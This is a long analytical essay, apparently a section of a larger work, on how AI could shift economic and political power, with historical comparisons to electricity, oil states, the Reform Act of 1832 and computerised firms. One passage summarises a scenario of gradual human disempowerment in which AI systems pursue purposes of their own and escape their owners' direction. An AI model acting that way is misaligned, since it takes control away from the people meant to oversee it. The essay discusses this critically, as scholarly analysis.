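Some legal scholars want governments to regulate AI as they do utilities. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the markets for chips, cloud computing and models are concentrated or likely to become so. They propose that large suppliers treat customers equally, that governments stop some suppliers from competing with their own customers, and that the state offer its own computing or models as a "public option".

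A dispute over Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool that uses other companies' models, shows what equal treatment would change. SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, bought Cursor. OpenAI then said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (August 2026) that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, proposing 12 November as the date. A regulated electricity company cannot disconnect a factory because one of the electricity company's rivals has bought it. Cursor can use other developers' models, so losing OpenAI's is less serious than a power cut, but it has no general right to buy from any of them.

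Setting prices would be harder to justify. Commissions usually let a utility charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fixed return on its capital. *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (Averch and Johnson, 1962) showed that this can encourage a company to invest too much, since a larger investment allows a larger profit. AI companies already have enough incentive to build data centres, and competition has cut prices much faster than a commission probably would.

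A duty to serve everyone could also conflict with safety. Electricity companies do not have to ask what a motor is for, but an AI developer may have good reason to refuse a customer who wants help breaking into computer systems. A regulator would need to know a lot about the models to decide which refusals protect the public and which protect the developer's business.

Audits are one way to get that information. In 2021, New York City passed one of the first laws to require them. Employers may use software that largely decides whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and they publish a summary of the audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers could decide for themselves whether it covered their software.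 Early electricity commissions would have achieved little if utilities could have decided whether the rules applied to them.

The largest developers have so far promised outside audits voluntarily. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that includes external auditors (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that dislikes an auditor's findings can leave. Insull also invited oversight, but the commissions he helped create could set his prices whether or not he agreed.

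### Does power go to the inventor or the adopter?

Many scholars of international relations think a country rises by dominating the most important new industry of its time. Britain did so with cotton and steam engines, and later powers did so with chemicals, electrical goods or electronics. On this "leading-sector" view, the country that makes the breakthroughs earns monopoly profits for a while and uses the wealth to become more powerful.

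Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, disagrees in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that general-purpose technologies matter most, and that the greatest benefit goes to the country that spreads them through the most industries, whoever invented them. This takes decades, and it requires large numbers of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary uses. Ding calls the schools and professional bodies that train them "skill infrastructure". His three historical cases run as follows:

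| Period | Leader in a new industry | What spread widely, and where | Training that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Britain, in cotton | Mechanisation, in Britain | Evening lectures at mechanics' institutes |
| 1870–1914 | Germany, in chemicals | Machine tools and interchangeable parts, in the United States | Engineering schools and shared technical standards |
| 1960–2000 | Japan, in consumer electronics | Computers, in the United States | Computer science degrees |

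Britain is the least useful of these cases for choosing between the two views, because it both led in the new industries and spread machinery most widely. Germany is a better test. Its chemists were the best in the world, and its companies made most of the world's synthetic dyes before the First World War. But the United States did more to spread basic chemical processes across many industries, led in the use of machine tools, and became the strongest economy.

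The American case is about machine tools because electricity came too late to explain America's lead in productivity. American workers were already more productive than British ones before 1914, but factories gained most from electric motors in the 1920s. Ding's choice of machine tools is reasonable, but it shows how much the theory depends on identifying the right technology. If electricity had spread earlier, a historian could have credited it instead.

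Japan's experience supports Ding's argument most clearly. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because its companies led in memory chips and consumer electronics. But American firms made wider use of computers, especially in services, and American universities trained more people to write software. Productivity in the United States grew strongly in the 1990s, while Japan's economy stagnated.

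*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a debate between Ding and reviewers of his book. David Kang thinks Japan never had much chance of catching up, because its population was only about a third of America's, and he blames its slow growth on a failure to reform. Ding replies that Japan had about half as many people as America, which is closer to the census figures, and that its total output reached 71% of America's in the early 1990s. Kang's point about reform is harder to dismiss, since Japan also had a banking crisis and an ageing population, and slow use of computers was probably only part of the reason for its slow growth.

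Daniel Drezner objects that people can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight, so Ding's theory gives governments little help in choosing what to support. Politicians who followed it would also have to invest in something that may take decades to pay off. Ding answers that researchers can spot likely candidates early, for example by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. This helps, but a technology can appear in many patents without making any industry much more productive.

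The explanation from training has the same difficulty. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask which kinds of institution produce enough engineers, and Ding accepts in his reply that he has not specified them. Mechanics' institutes and computer science departments have little in common except that they taught useful skills to many people. Unless someone can identify good training before growth arrives, it is too easy to find it afterwards in a successful country.

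Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might do the complementary work needed for its own spread. If it did, a country would need far fewer engineers. The leading-sector view would also be stronger, because the country with the best AI systems could spread them quickly at home and deny them to others. As long as firms still need people for this work, Ding's argument remains the better guide.

### Electricity and armies

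Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, extend the argument to war. They expect a general-purpose technology to strengthen armed forces through many uses rather than one decisive weapon, and to increase the production of military equipment. They expect both effects to take decades, and the technology to help most where the military can draw on a strong civilian industry.

Armies and navies used electricity for searchlights, for aiming and firing guns, and above all for communication. By 1914 about half of Britain's battle fleet could fire its guns together from a central position. People in the late nineteenth century had expected electricity to produce spectacular weapons, which never appeared. As late as 1911 a magazine predicted waves of electricity that would destroy everything within hundreds of miles. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer and inventor who did much to promote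 electricity at sea, wrote in 1904 that radio had no military use.

The US Navy could have adopted radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to do so fully. Senior officers resisted because a captain at sea had been master of his ship, and radio allowed officials on land to give him orders. Military AI could similarly move decisions from commanders in the field to staff at headquarters who can see the same information.

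Civilian electrification also increased what countries could produce for war. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes in August 1914 and was building 30,000 a year by the end of the war. In the United States, many leading electrical manufacturers estimated that 90 to 95% of their factories were working for the government. The War Industries Board, a federal agency, restricted civilian use of electricity in some industrial areas to keep arms factories supplied. Utilities had decided whom to supply in peacetime, but the state could overrule them in an emergency.

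Russia's government could not make up for the country's weak electrical industry. The army paid for research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. It was good at a few things, such as electric mines, but had too few skilled people and depended on foreign transformers and instruments, which the First World War cut off. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian orders and captured about 100,000 men.

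Ding and Dafoe checked whether Russia was bad at adopting new weapons in general by looking at submarines, which have few other uses. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. This suggests that it could adopt a narrow technology despite its weak electrical industry. But a poor country can often afford 18 submarines when it cannot afford to equip and train a whole army, so the comparison does not separate the effect of electrical skills from that of poverty. Russian submarines also depended on German engines.

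If AI's full military effects take as long to arrive as electricity's did, they would come around the 2050s, counting from the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe offer this as a rough guide and say that technologies may now spread faster. Cyber operations are the most likely exception. An army needs years to train units and replace equipment, but a government with AI that is good at breaking into computers could use it as soon as it was ready.

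### What this means for the United States and China

If power goes to the country that leads in the new sector, the United States should protect its lead in chips and the most capable models, and China should try to close the gap. Britain tried to protect its own lead by banning the emigration of skilled craftsmen until 1824 and the export of many textile machines until 1843. Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789, having memorised the design of Arkwright's spinning machinery, and helped to start the American cotton industry. No one could memorise the design of a modern chip factory, so export controls on chips should work better than Britain's bans did, though no export control can recall a model whose weights are already public.

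Ding thinks American politicians worry too much about such leaks. He thinks the United States is well placed to spread AI through its economy, and that turning away Chinese students would harm the country by reducing its number of engineers. Ding (2023) had earlier told a Senate committee that measures of innovation overstate China's ability to turn technology into lasting growth. He limited the claim to economic competition, so a country could still be right to restrict chip exports for military reasons, even if this did nothing for its growth.

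China now seems to be following Ding's advice. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to put AI to use, not to build artificial general intelligence. In its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, China's State Council set targets of 70% use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The American bank JPMorganChase considers the United States ahead in the most advanced models and computing, but says China has many AI engineers, cheap models and plentiful energy. If that is right, China has much of what a country needs under Ding's theory, and the theory could be correct even if his forecast for the United States is wrong.

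Surveys do not settle whether China or the United States is ahead in using AI. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that survey results conflict depending on who is asked and what is counted. In a July 2024 survey by the software company SAS, 83% of Chinese organisations said they used generative AI, compared with 65% of American ones. But 24% of the American organisations said they had fully implemented it, against 19% of the Chinese ones. Official targets have a similar weakness, because a local government can report that most devices include AI even if hardly anyone has changed how they work.

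Open-weight models make it easier to benefit from AI without leading in it. Several of the best ones come from Chinese companies, and an American firm can download them and run them on its own computers. No one can switch off a copy that a firm already has, though the developer can stop releasing new ones. By contrast, a country that rents its AI from foreign companies could use AI more widely than any other country and still lose access in a conflict, much as Russia lost its supply of German electrical equipment in 1914.

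## Industrialisation and the political power of workers

Few of the weavers who petitioned Parliament in the early nineteenth century could vote, but by 1928 nearly every British adult could. Britain industrialised over roughly the same period, and many economists and political scientists think this helped ordinary people win the vote. Factories, tax offices and armies came to depend on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate. If that dependence gave people political power, AI that ended it could take that power away.

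### Why industry might favour democracy

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers granted rights to their subjects while bargaining with them for taxes and soldiers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that governments also needed people's labour. A government that taxes wages gains when people earn more, so it has a reason to pay for schools. A government that relies on conscripts needs them to fight willingly.

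Schools are a doubtful example, though. Agustina Paglayan, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, argued in *Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) that governments expanded primary schooling after internal conflicts to teach children obedience. A state that depends on its people can respond by controlling them more closely.

*Is Democracy a Fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) draws on work by Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson to explain how industrialisation also changed what the rich had to fear. Before industrialisation, most wealth was farmland, which a government can easily divide among the poor. A car factory is much harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefited from some of what voters wanted, including schools. Meanwhile, refusing to share power became more dangerous, because city crowds could gather quickly, armies had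 trained ordinary men to use weapons, and a stoppage in one industry could halt several others.

Garfinkel thinks widespread automation would reverse most of these changes. Strikes would achieve nothing, machines could put down protests, and educating people would no longer make anyone else richer. The rich would also have more to fear from voters, since a large class living on welfare would have little reason to respect fortunes that did not come from their owners' work.

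He adds that states first appeared about 5,000 years ago and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. Assuming that people and states still exist in a thousand years, Garfinkel thinks there is about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than do now. The historical record only weakly supports so high a probability, because some trends end after two centuries and others continue. The craze for witch-hunting in early modern Europe ended after about two centuries, but Christianity and Islam kept spreading for much longer. Without a count of how often each kind of trend occurs, the forecast depends mainly on the economic argument.

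Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, also argues that democracy grew out of unusual conditions that may not last, and already sees signs of decline. AI can hardly have caused most of that decline. The American organisation Freedom House recorded a fall in global freedom every year from 2006 to 2024, and for most of that time AI could replace very few workers.

The political scientist Carles Boix connects democracy with a later stage of industrialisation. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, Boix (2023) writes that in the first stage, both the right and the left thought democracy and capitalism were incompatible. Early mills employed unskilled people at low wages, and a poor majority might have voted to take the owners' property. With electricity and the assembly line, factories replaced many unskilled workers with people who could read a machine's instructions and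 install or repair it, according to *How modern technology could bring democracy to a crossroads*, an account of Boix's 2019 book in Pearls and Irritations. These workers earned more and had more to lose from upheaval, so owners could accept their having the vote.

The dates fit only part of this account. Ford introduced the moving assembly line in 1913, when about 60% of British men and nearly all French and German men could already vote. Boix's argument therefore explains why democracy survived in rich industrial countries better than it explains why working men got the vote. It also suggests that, with AI, how earnings are spread will matter as well as how many people have jobs.

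### When a revolt is worth the cost

*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) gives a simple condition for when revolution is a credible threat. Suppose a rich elite governs, but everyone else can overthrow it by acting together. A revolt destroys part of the country's income, and the rebels share what is left. They gain from revolting if the elite's share of income is larger than the share the revolt would destroy. Otherwise, the elite can ignore the threat.

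If the elite receives 50% of income, and a revolt would destroy 30% and let the people keep the rest, the people would go from 50% of current income to 70%. To prevent the revolt, the elite has to give up at least 20%, which leaves it with 30% instead of nothing. If automated policing raises the loss to 60%, a revolt would leave the people with only 40%, so the elite can refuse to give up anything.

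| | Ordinary policing | Automated policing | Automated policing and automated work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's share of income | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Share a revolt would destroy | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| People's income without a revolt | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| People's income after a revolt | 70 | 40 | 40 |
| Is the threat credible? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the last column, machines also take over most work and the elite's share rises to 90%. People then have so little to lose that revolt becomes worthwhile again, which pessimists about AI tend to leave out. But the model assumes that a revolt succeeds if enough people join it. If surveillance and armed drones made defeat certain, no degree of inequality would make a revolt worthwhile. Dafoe lists surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons among the things that could make totalitarian government more robust.

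Money alone may not satisfy people threatening revolt, because the elite can stop paying once the danger has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites gave people the vote for this reason, since it let them defend their gains afterwards. An elite can also use force, if force is cheaper than conceding. For example, an elite that would concede when concessions cost 20 and loyal soldiers cost 25 would use force instead if machines could do the soldiers' work for 5.

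### The riots before the Reform Act

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is a good test of this theory. It gave seats in Parliament to industrial towns that had none, such as Manchester, and raised the share of men in England and Wales who could vote to about one in five. In the two years before the Act, farm workers across southern and eastern England had smashed threshing machines and burned hayricks in the Swing riots.

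In *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, Aidt and Franck (2015) counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies. They compared this with the share of each constituency's seats that supporters of reform won in the 1831 election, when only 344,000 people could vote. Nearby riots made voters more likely to choose reformers. The comparison is more convincing than one between countries because all these places had the same government and much the same national news. Still, riots did not break out at random, and districts with angry labourers may have differed from others in ways that also favoured reform.

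The rioters' influence fits poorly with the view that political power comes from being needed at work. Threshing machines were taking away their winter jobs, so farmers needed them less than before, but they had influence because they were dangerous. Most farm labourers did not get the vote themselves until 1884, so even a successful threat may mainly benefit other people. If the same holds today, people would not become politically powerless just because they lost their economic value, as long as they could still cause trouble.

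Members of Parliament responded to different pressures than voters did. On 22 March 1831, the House of Commons approved the reform bill's second reading by a single vote. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What motivates an oligarchic elite to democratize?*, studied how each member voted. Unrest in towns had some influence on their votes, but unrest in the countryside had none. Peaceful campaigning also mattered, and some members supported the bill because their counties would gain seats. This is compatible with the finding about voters, because these members had won their seats in 1830, before most of the riots, and voters who had seen the violence could replace them only at the next election.

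Economic development explains less of the result. *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, another study of votes on the Act, by Aidt and Franck, found only limited support for modernisation theory, which holds that countries become more democratic as they develop. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that threats of revolution also led to reforms in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa.

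### Soldiers and votes

Governments extended the vote during or soon after many major wars. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that they did so because conscripts fight hard only if they expect something in return, and a promise of money after the war is worth little unless they can also vote for the government that has to keep it. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to all men over 21 and many women over 30, and the electorate grew from about 8 million to 21 million. Denmark and the Netherlands widened their electorates during the First World War without fighting in it, though both had called up many men in case they had to.

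In *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied inheritance taxes from 1816 to 2000. They found that governments taxed large inheritances much more heavily after mobilising their populations for war, whereas extending the vote had little effect. This helps Garfinkel's case, because it suggests that a government's need for soldiers does more than votes alone to make the rich share their wealth.

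That need has already declined. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) covers thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Railways made huge armies possible in the nineteenth century by moving and supplying them, and long-range precision weapons made such armies less useful in the late twentieth. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, partly because it was drafting eighteen-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. The draft ended two years later, but eighteen-year-olds kept the vote.

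People can keep political rights after the original reason for them has gone. A main argument for lowering the American voting age to eighteen in 1971 was that men that age could be drafted, and eighteen-year-olds kept the vote after the draft ended in 1973. But the government still needed them as workers and taxpayers. No country has yet lost its need for soldiers, workers and taxpayers at the same time.

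### Other reasons for extending the vote

Some politicians extended the vote to defeat their rivals. In 1867, Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives gave the vote to many working men in the towns, going further than a Liberal bill they had helped to defeat the year before. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that part of the British elite wanted a larger electorate because it would make politicians spend on clean water and sewers instead of favours for a few supporters.

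Industrialisation was not necessary for democracy, and ideas also helped extend the vote. Most white American men could vote by 1840, when most Americans still worked on farms, and the American Revolution had made it hard to defend limiting the vote to the rich. Independent India gave the vote to all adults in 1950, when it was a poor agricultural country.

The theory of revolt does not explain women's suffrage well. Women had worked and paid taxes for centuries without getting the vote, and no government expected them to overthrow it. Many of the women who made shells for the British army in the First World War were under 30, so the Act of 1918 did not give them the vote. In *Conquered or Granted?*, Adam Przeworski (2009) compared extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that poorer men generally forced governments to give them the vote, whereas women got it when parties already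 competing in elections expected to gain from it.

These explanations lead to different forecasts for AI. If elites shared power only because they feared revolt, they might take it back once revolt became hopeless. If parties extended the vote to win elections, they would still have a reason to protect it after AI had taken people's jobs, because millions of unemployed people could vote against a party that tried to take it away.

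Industrialisation has also not been enough to produce democracy. The Soviet Union needed enormous numbers of workers and soldiers but never let them choose their government. Germany was a leading industrial country when the Nazis abolished democracy there in 1933. American plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. In the Gulf states, foreigners do most of the work in private firms and cannot vote, while citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, receive generous benefits. People gain power from being needed only if they can refuse to work without suffering something worse. These cases make the prediction about AI less certain in both directions, because many people who are needed have had no power and some who are hardly needed live well.

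### Is income from AI like income from oil?

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare income from AI with income from oil in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on payments for a natural resource instead of taxes on its people. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose their incentive to invest in people, as some rulers of oil states have. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

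In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that exported more oil were less democratic, even after he allowed for other differences between them. This was true both in the Middle East and elsewhere. He gives three possible reasons. A government with oil can keep taxes low and buy support, so fewer people demand a say in how it spends money. The government can also pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, growth from oil may not bring the changes in education and work that usually help democracy.

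Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits Drago and Laine's argument well, because farming employs many people and its income goes mostly to them, whereas a few workers can produce a great deal of oil. The evidence that taxes lead to demands for representation is weaker. Ross cites John Waterbury, a specialist on the Middle East, who found that heavy taxes in the region had often led to revolts but hardly ever to demands for democracy.

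Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the whole pattern in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800, so that lasting differences between countries, such as religion or colonial history, could not distort the result. They found no tendency for resource wealth to prevent democracy. They judged that at most eight of the 53 countries that relied on resources had suffered politically as a result.

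Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost exactly the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the larger producers. Most of Haber and Menaldo's data came from before this change. In 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person, compared with 49 in 2006.

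Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept new contracts, and rulers could spend the profits themselves. Andersen and Ross also point out a mistake in Haber and Menaldo's reasoning about the 53 countries. Many of them did become more democratic, but they should be compared with countries without oil, which moved further and faster towards democracy.

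AI today looks more like oil before the 1970s, since private companies collect most of the income. The danger Drago and Laine describe would grow if governments came to depend on taxes from those companies, or owned them. But governments would probably use the same revenue to pay for a basic income for people who lost their jobs to AI, so a policy that protected people from poverty could also leave their government relying on AI revenue, as the rulers of oil states rely on oil revenue.

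The evidence that oil entrenches dictatorships is stronger than the evidence that it undermines democracies. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) finds robust evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments stay in power. Marco Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Latin America's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its people now own a fund worth over $300,000 per person. But Norwegians also work and pay taxes, so their example doesn't show what would happen to a democracy that needed neither its people's work nor their taxes.

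Two dictatorships show how much the threat of revolt can matter. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers in Oman and most other Gulf monarchies built welfare states because they feared rebellion. Oman's sultan had faced a long rebellion in the province of Dhofar. Although he needed few of his subjects to produce oil, he had to keep the population from joining the rebels. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and drones would remove this reason for generosity too.

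### Losing influence without a seizure of power

Drago and Laine mostly expect people to lose power to other people. Kulveit and colleagues describe how all of humanity could lose power to systems that nobody directs, even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system plans a takeover. In the terms used earlier, their main concern is human direction, whereas Garfinkel's is state power.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people keep the economy, culture and the state roughly in line with their interests in two ways. People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also cannot work without people, which matters more according to the paper. American workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so most production has had to serve people who work and shop.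 If AI did the work, less of this income would reach them. Competition would also push firms to let AI systems make more and more economic decisions, such as choosing investments and suppliers.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an idea that severely harms its believers tends to disappear when their community fails. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea might survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. People shared its conversations online, the texts became part of the training data for later models, and users could bring out the same personality in other companies' models with a few lines of text.

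Elections might continue while politicians relied on AI systems to propose, write and explain laws. Ministers would still sign the laws, but few people could judge them without asking another AI system. The state would also depend less on officials and soldiers who can refuse an order.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on one system to correct another, for example on voters to make the government share out the profits from AI, only moves the problem from one system to the other. Citizens who once paid for the government would now depend on it for their income, so they would have less power over it just when they needed more. Companies could also use their profits to influence the law and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

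They describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but decide little. In the other, people cannot afford food or land because AI systems put these to more profitable use. Their example of the milder outcome is Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and a wider audience than ever but whose societies have little influence over the countries around them.

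The harsher outcome requires AI systems to spend money on purposes of their own. As long as people own the systems and can direct them, the economy will serve people's wishes, though perhaps only those of a few owners. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, and that some systems might in effect own themselves. But an owner could notice that the dividends had stopped without following every decision, and could then replace the system. Their argument is more convincing about ordinary people losing influence than about owners losing it.

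*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. Societies under that much strain might interrupt the process. Unemployed voters could elect a government that restricted AI, or riots and strikes could disrupt data centre construction. Either would slow the process while people still had the power to change it.

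### Could votes outlast the need for workers?

Retired people have political power even though employers and armies do not need them. Most receive more from the state than they pay in tax, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. The comparison with a whole population without work is limited, because retired people have allies among younger workers, who expect to retire one day and many of whom have parents who depend on a pension. A whole population without work would have no such allies among taxpayers.

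Wealth also seems to protect democracy. Przeworski and colleagues found in *Democracy and Development* (2000) that no democracy had ever collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975, though Thailand's later coups have weakened the pattern. Boix doubts that automation will necessarily endanger democracy, partly because incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than when industrialisation began. This is reassuring if AI makes most people richer, or at least no poorer, but much less so if average income rises only because the few people who own the machines get richer.

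Having the vote also encourages people to use other forms of influence. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that people petitioned more in places that gained representation under the Reform Act, partly because they had become better organised, and less in places that lost it. A government that wanted to weaken democracy would therefore meet organised opposition at first, but less of it after each success.

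Law, habit and property can protect old privileges for a long time. Britain's hereditary lords kept a veto over most laws until 1911, centuries after kings had stopped relying on them to bring armed men to war. The elected government took the veto away after they used it against a popular budget. Ordinary voters who had lost their economic value might also keep their rights for generations, provided they did not stand in the way of someone powerful enough to take those rights away.

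In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes an extreme case in which workers lose everything, which he considers unlikely but possible. He argues that throughout history, people with capital have depended on skilled people and ordinary workers. AI and robots could end that dependence, and the rich would then have no reason to pay for public schools or a basic income. Advanced countries built their welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions, and that danger would be gone too. People might also stop learning skills in which they could not compete with AI, which would make them easier to replace. His closest precedent is colonial powers' destruction of indigenous societies. A milder one is the samurai, whose swordsmanship lost its value once conscripted peasants had modern rifles.

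The colonial comparison fits the argument about economic need in one important respect. Settlers in North America and Australia mostly wanted indigenous people's land, not their labour, and so had little reason to keep them alive or nearby. Otherwise the comparison fits badly, because European diseases killed a large part of the indigenous population, and because the settlers came from outside, with governments that had never answered to the people they displaced.

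The removal of the Cherokee shows the danger of relying on law alone. The Cherokee had farms, schools and a written constitution, and in 1832 the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over their land. But they could not vote in American elections, and six years later the federal government sent soldiers to drive them west. Thousands died. People who lost their economic value to AI while they could still vote would be in a much stronger position than the Cherokee were, especially if they acted before the government could do without human soldiers.

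## Computers and the hierarchy of the firm

Rulers have needed ordinary people for their labour, their taxes and their willingness to fight. Senior managers also need their subordinates' knowledge. The head of a supermarket chain could not see which shop was about to run out of milk, so chains used to let each shop's manager decide how much to order. A computer can send that information to head office. People have predicted since the 1950s that the decision would move there too, and enough time has passed to check whether they were right.

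### Forecasts from 1958 and 1960

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, who taught at American business schools, published "Management in the 1980's" in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958. They introduced the term "information technology" for a combination of fast computers, mathematical methods for making decisions, and programs that would simulate thinking.

Large companies were then giving more power to their divisions, and Leavitt and Whisler expected computers to reverse this. Taylor's followers had taken the planning of factory work away from workers, and programs would now take planning away from middle managers. There would be fewer middle managers, and most of those left would have more routine, lower-status jobs. Senior managers would do more of the planning themselves, with help from a new group of researchers and analysts. Leavitt and Whisler compared the resulting firm to a football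 balanced on the point of a church bell, because so few people would connect the top to the rest.

In 1958 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, wrote with Allen Newell that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity", including judgement and intuition. In "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?" (1960), Simon predicted that within 25 years machines would be technically able to do any job in an organisation.

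He did not expect mass unemployment. People would specialise in the work where they had a comparative advantage, and more of them would have jobs dealing with others face to face. Programs would make routine decisions, such as how much stock to order, and this would centralise some decisions that middle managers used to make. But firms would still be hierarchies, with people handling the unusual decisions.

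### How the forecasts turned out

Myers's *The Impact of Computers on Management* (1967) provided early evidence that firms still had middle managers and had centralised information more than decisions. One reason was that the technology did less than its buyers had hoped. During the 1960s, many companies tried and failed to build a single system that would give executives all the information they needed.

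By the 1990s nearly all of the thousand largest American companies claimed to have cut staff since the early 1980s, and many people credited computers. Yet earlier research had found that computers increased the number of middle managers. *Middle Management Downsizing*, a 1997 study of American city governments, offers a way to reconcile these findings. Cities with more computing had fewer middle managers if senior officials controlled both the computers and the main decisions, but more if people lower down controlled them. The people who already had power seem to have used computers to protect their positions.

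*The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2006) found that large American companies did lose layers of management. Between 1986 and the late 1990s, the number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four to about seven, and the number of levels between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by about a quarter. But computers may not have been the main cause. Guadalupe and Wulf later showed that companies cut layers when foreign competition increased. David Gordon's *Fat and Mean* (1996) pointed out that managers' share of American jobs kept growing while companies announced that they were cutting managers.

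| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Leavitt and Whisler: fewer middle managers | Mostly wrong. Large firms cut layers, but managers' share of jobs rose |
| Leavitt and Whisler: senior managers take back decisions | Right for some retail chains, mixed in manufacturing |
| Leavitt and Whisler: analysts join top management | Partly right. Firms hired many analysts, mostly below the top |
| Simon: machines able to do any job by 1985 | Wrong |
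| Simon: programs make routine decisions, but hierarchies survive | Right |
| Simon: more people in face-to-face work | Right |

Simon was wrong about what machines would be able to do but largely right about organisations, because he asked which work people would keep as well as which work machines could take over. Leavitt and Whisler treated information technology as having a single effect, which was to move decisions up the hierarchy. Economists later found that it has at least two effects, one moving decisions up and the other moving them down.

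### Why firms have layers

Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, starts from the fact that knowledge is expensive to acquire. If every worker learned to solve every problem, a firm would pay to teach many people things they rarely used. It is cheaper to teach workers the common problems and have them pass the rare ones up to a manager who knows more. But each question takes up the manager's time, so the firm has to weigh the cost of teaching workers more against the cost of paying managers to answer their questions.

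Suppose each clerk at an insurer handles 100 claims a week. Basic training costs £50 a week per clerk and covers the 80 most common claims. Extended training costs £120 and covers 90, and full training costs £200 and covers 96. Clerks ask a manager about each claim their training doesn't cover. Managers cost £30 an hour and take 20 minutes per question, so each question costs £10. With basic training, the weekly cost per clerk is £50 for training plus £200 for questions, or £250 in total. The table gives this total for each level of training, with the cheapest in bold.

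| Training | Claims passed up | At the start | Training costs half as much | Questions take half as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | £250 | £225 | **£150** |
| Extended | 10 | **£220** | £160 | £170 |
| Full | 4 | £240 | **£140** | £220 |

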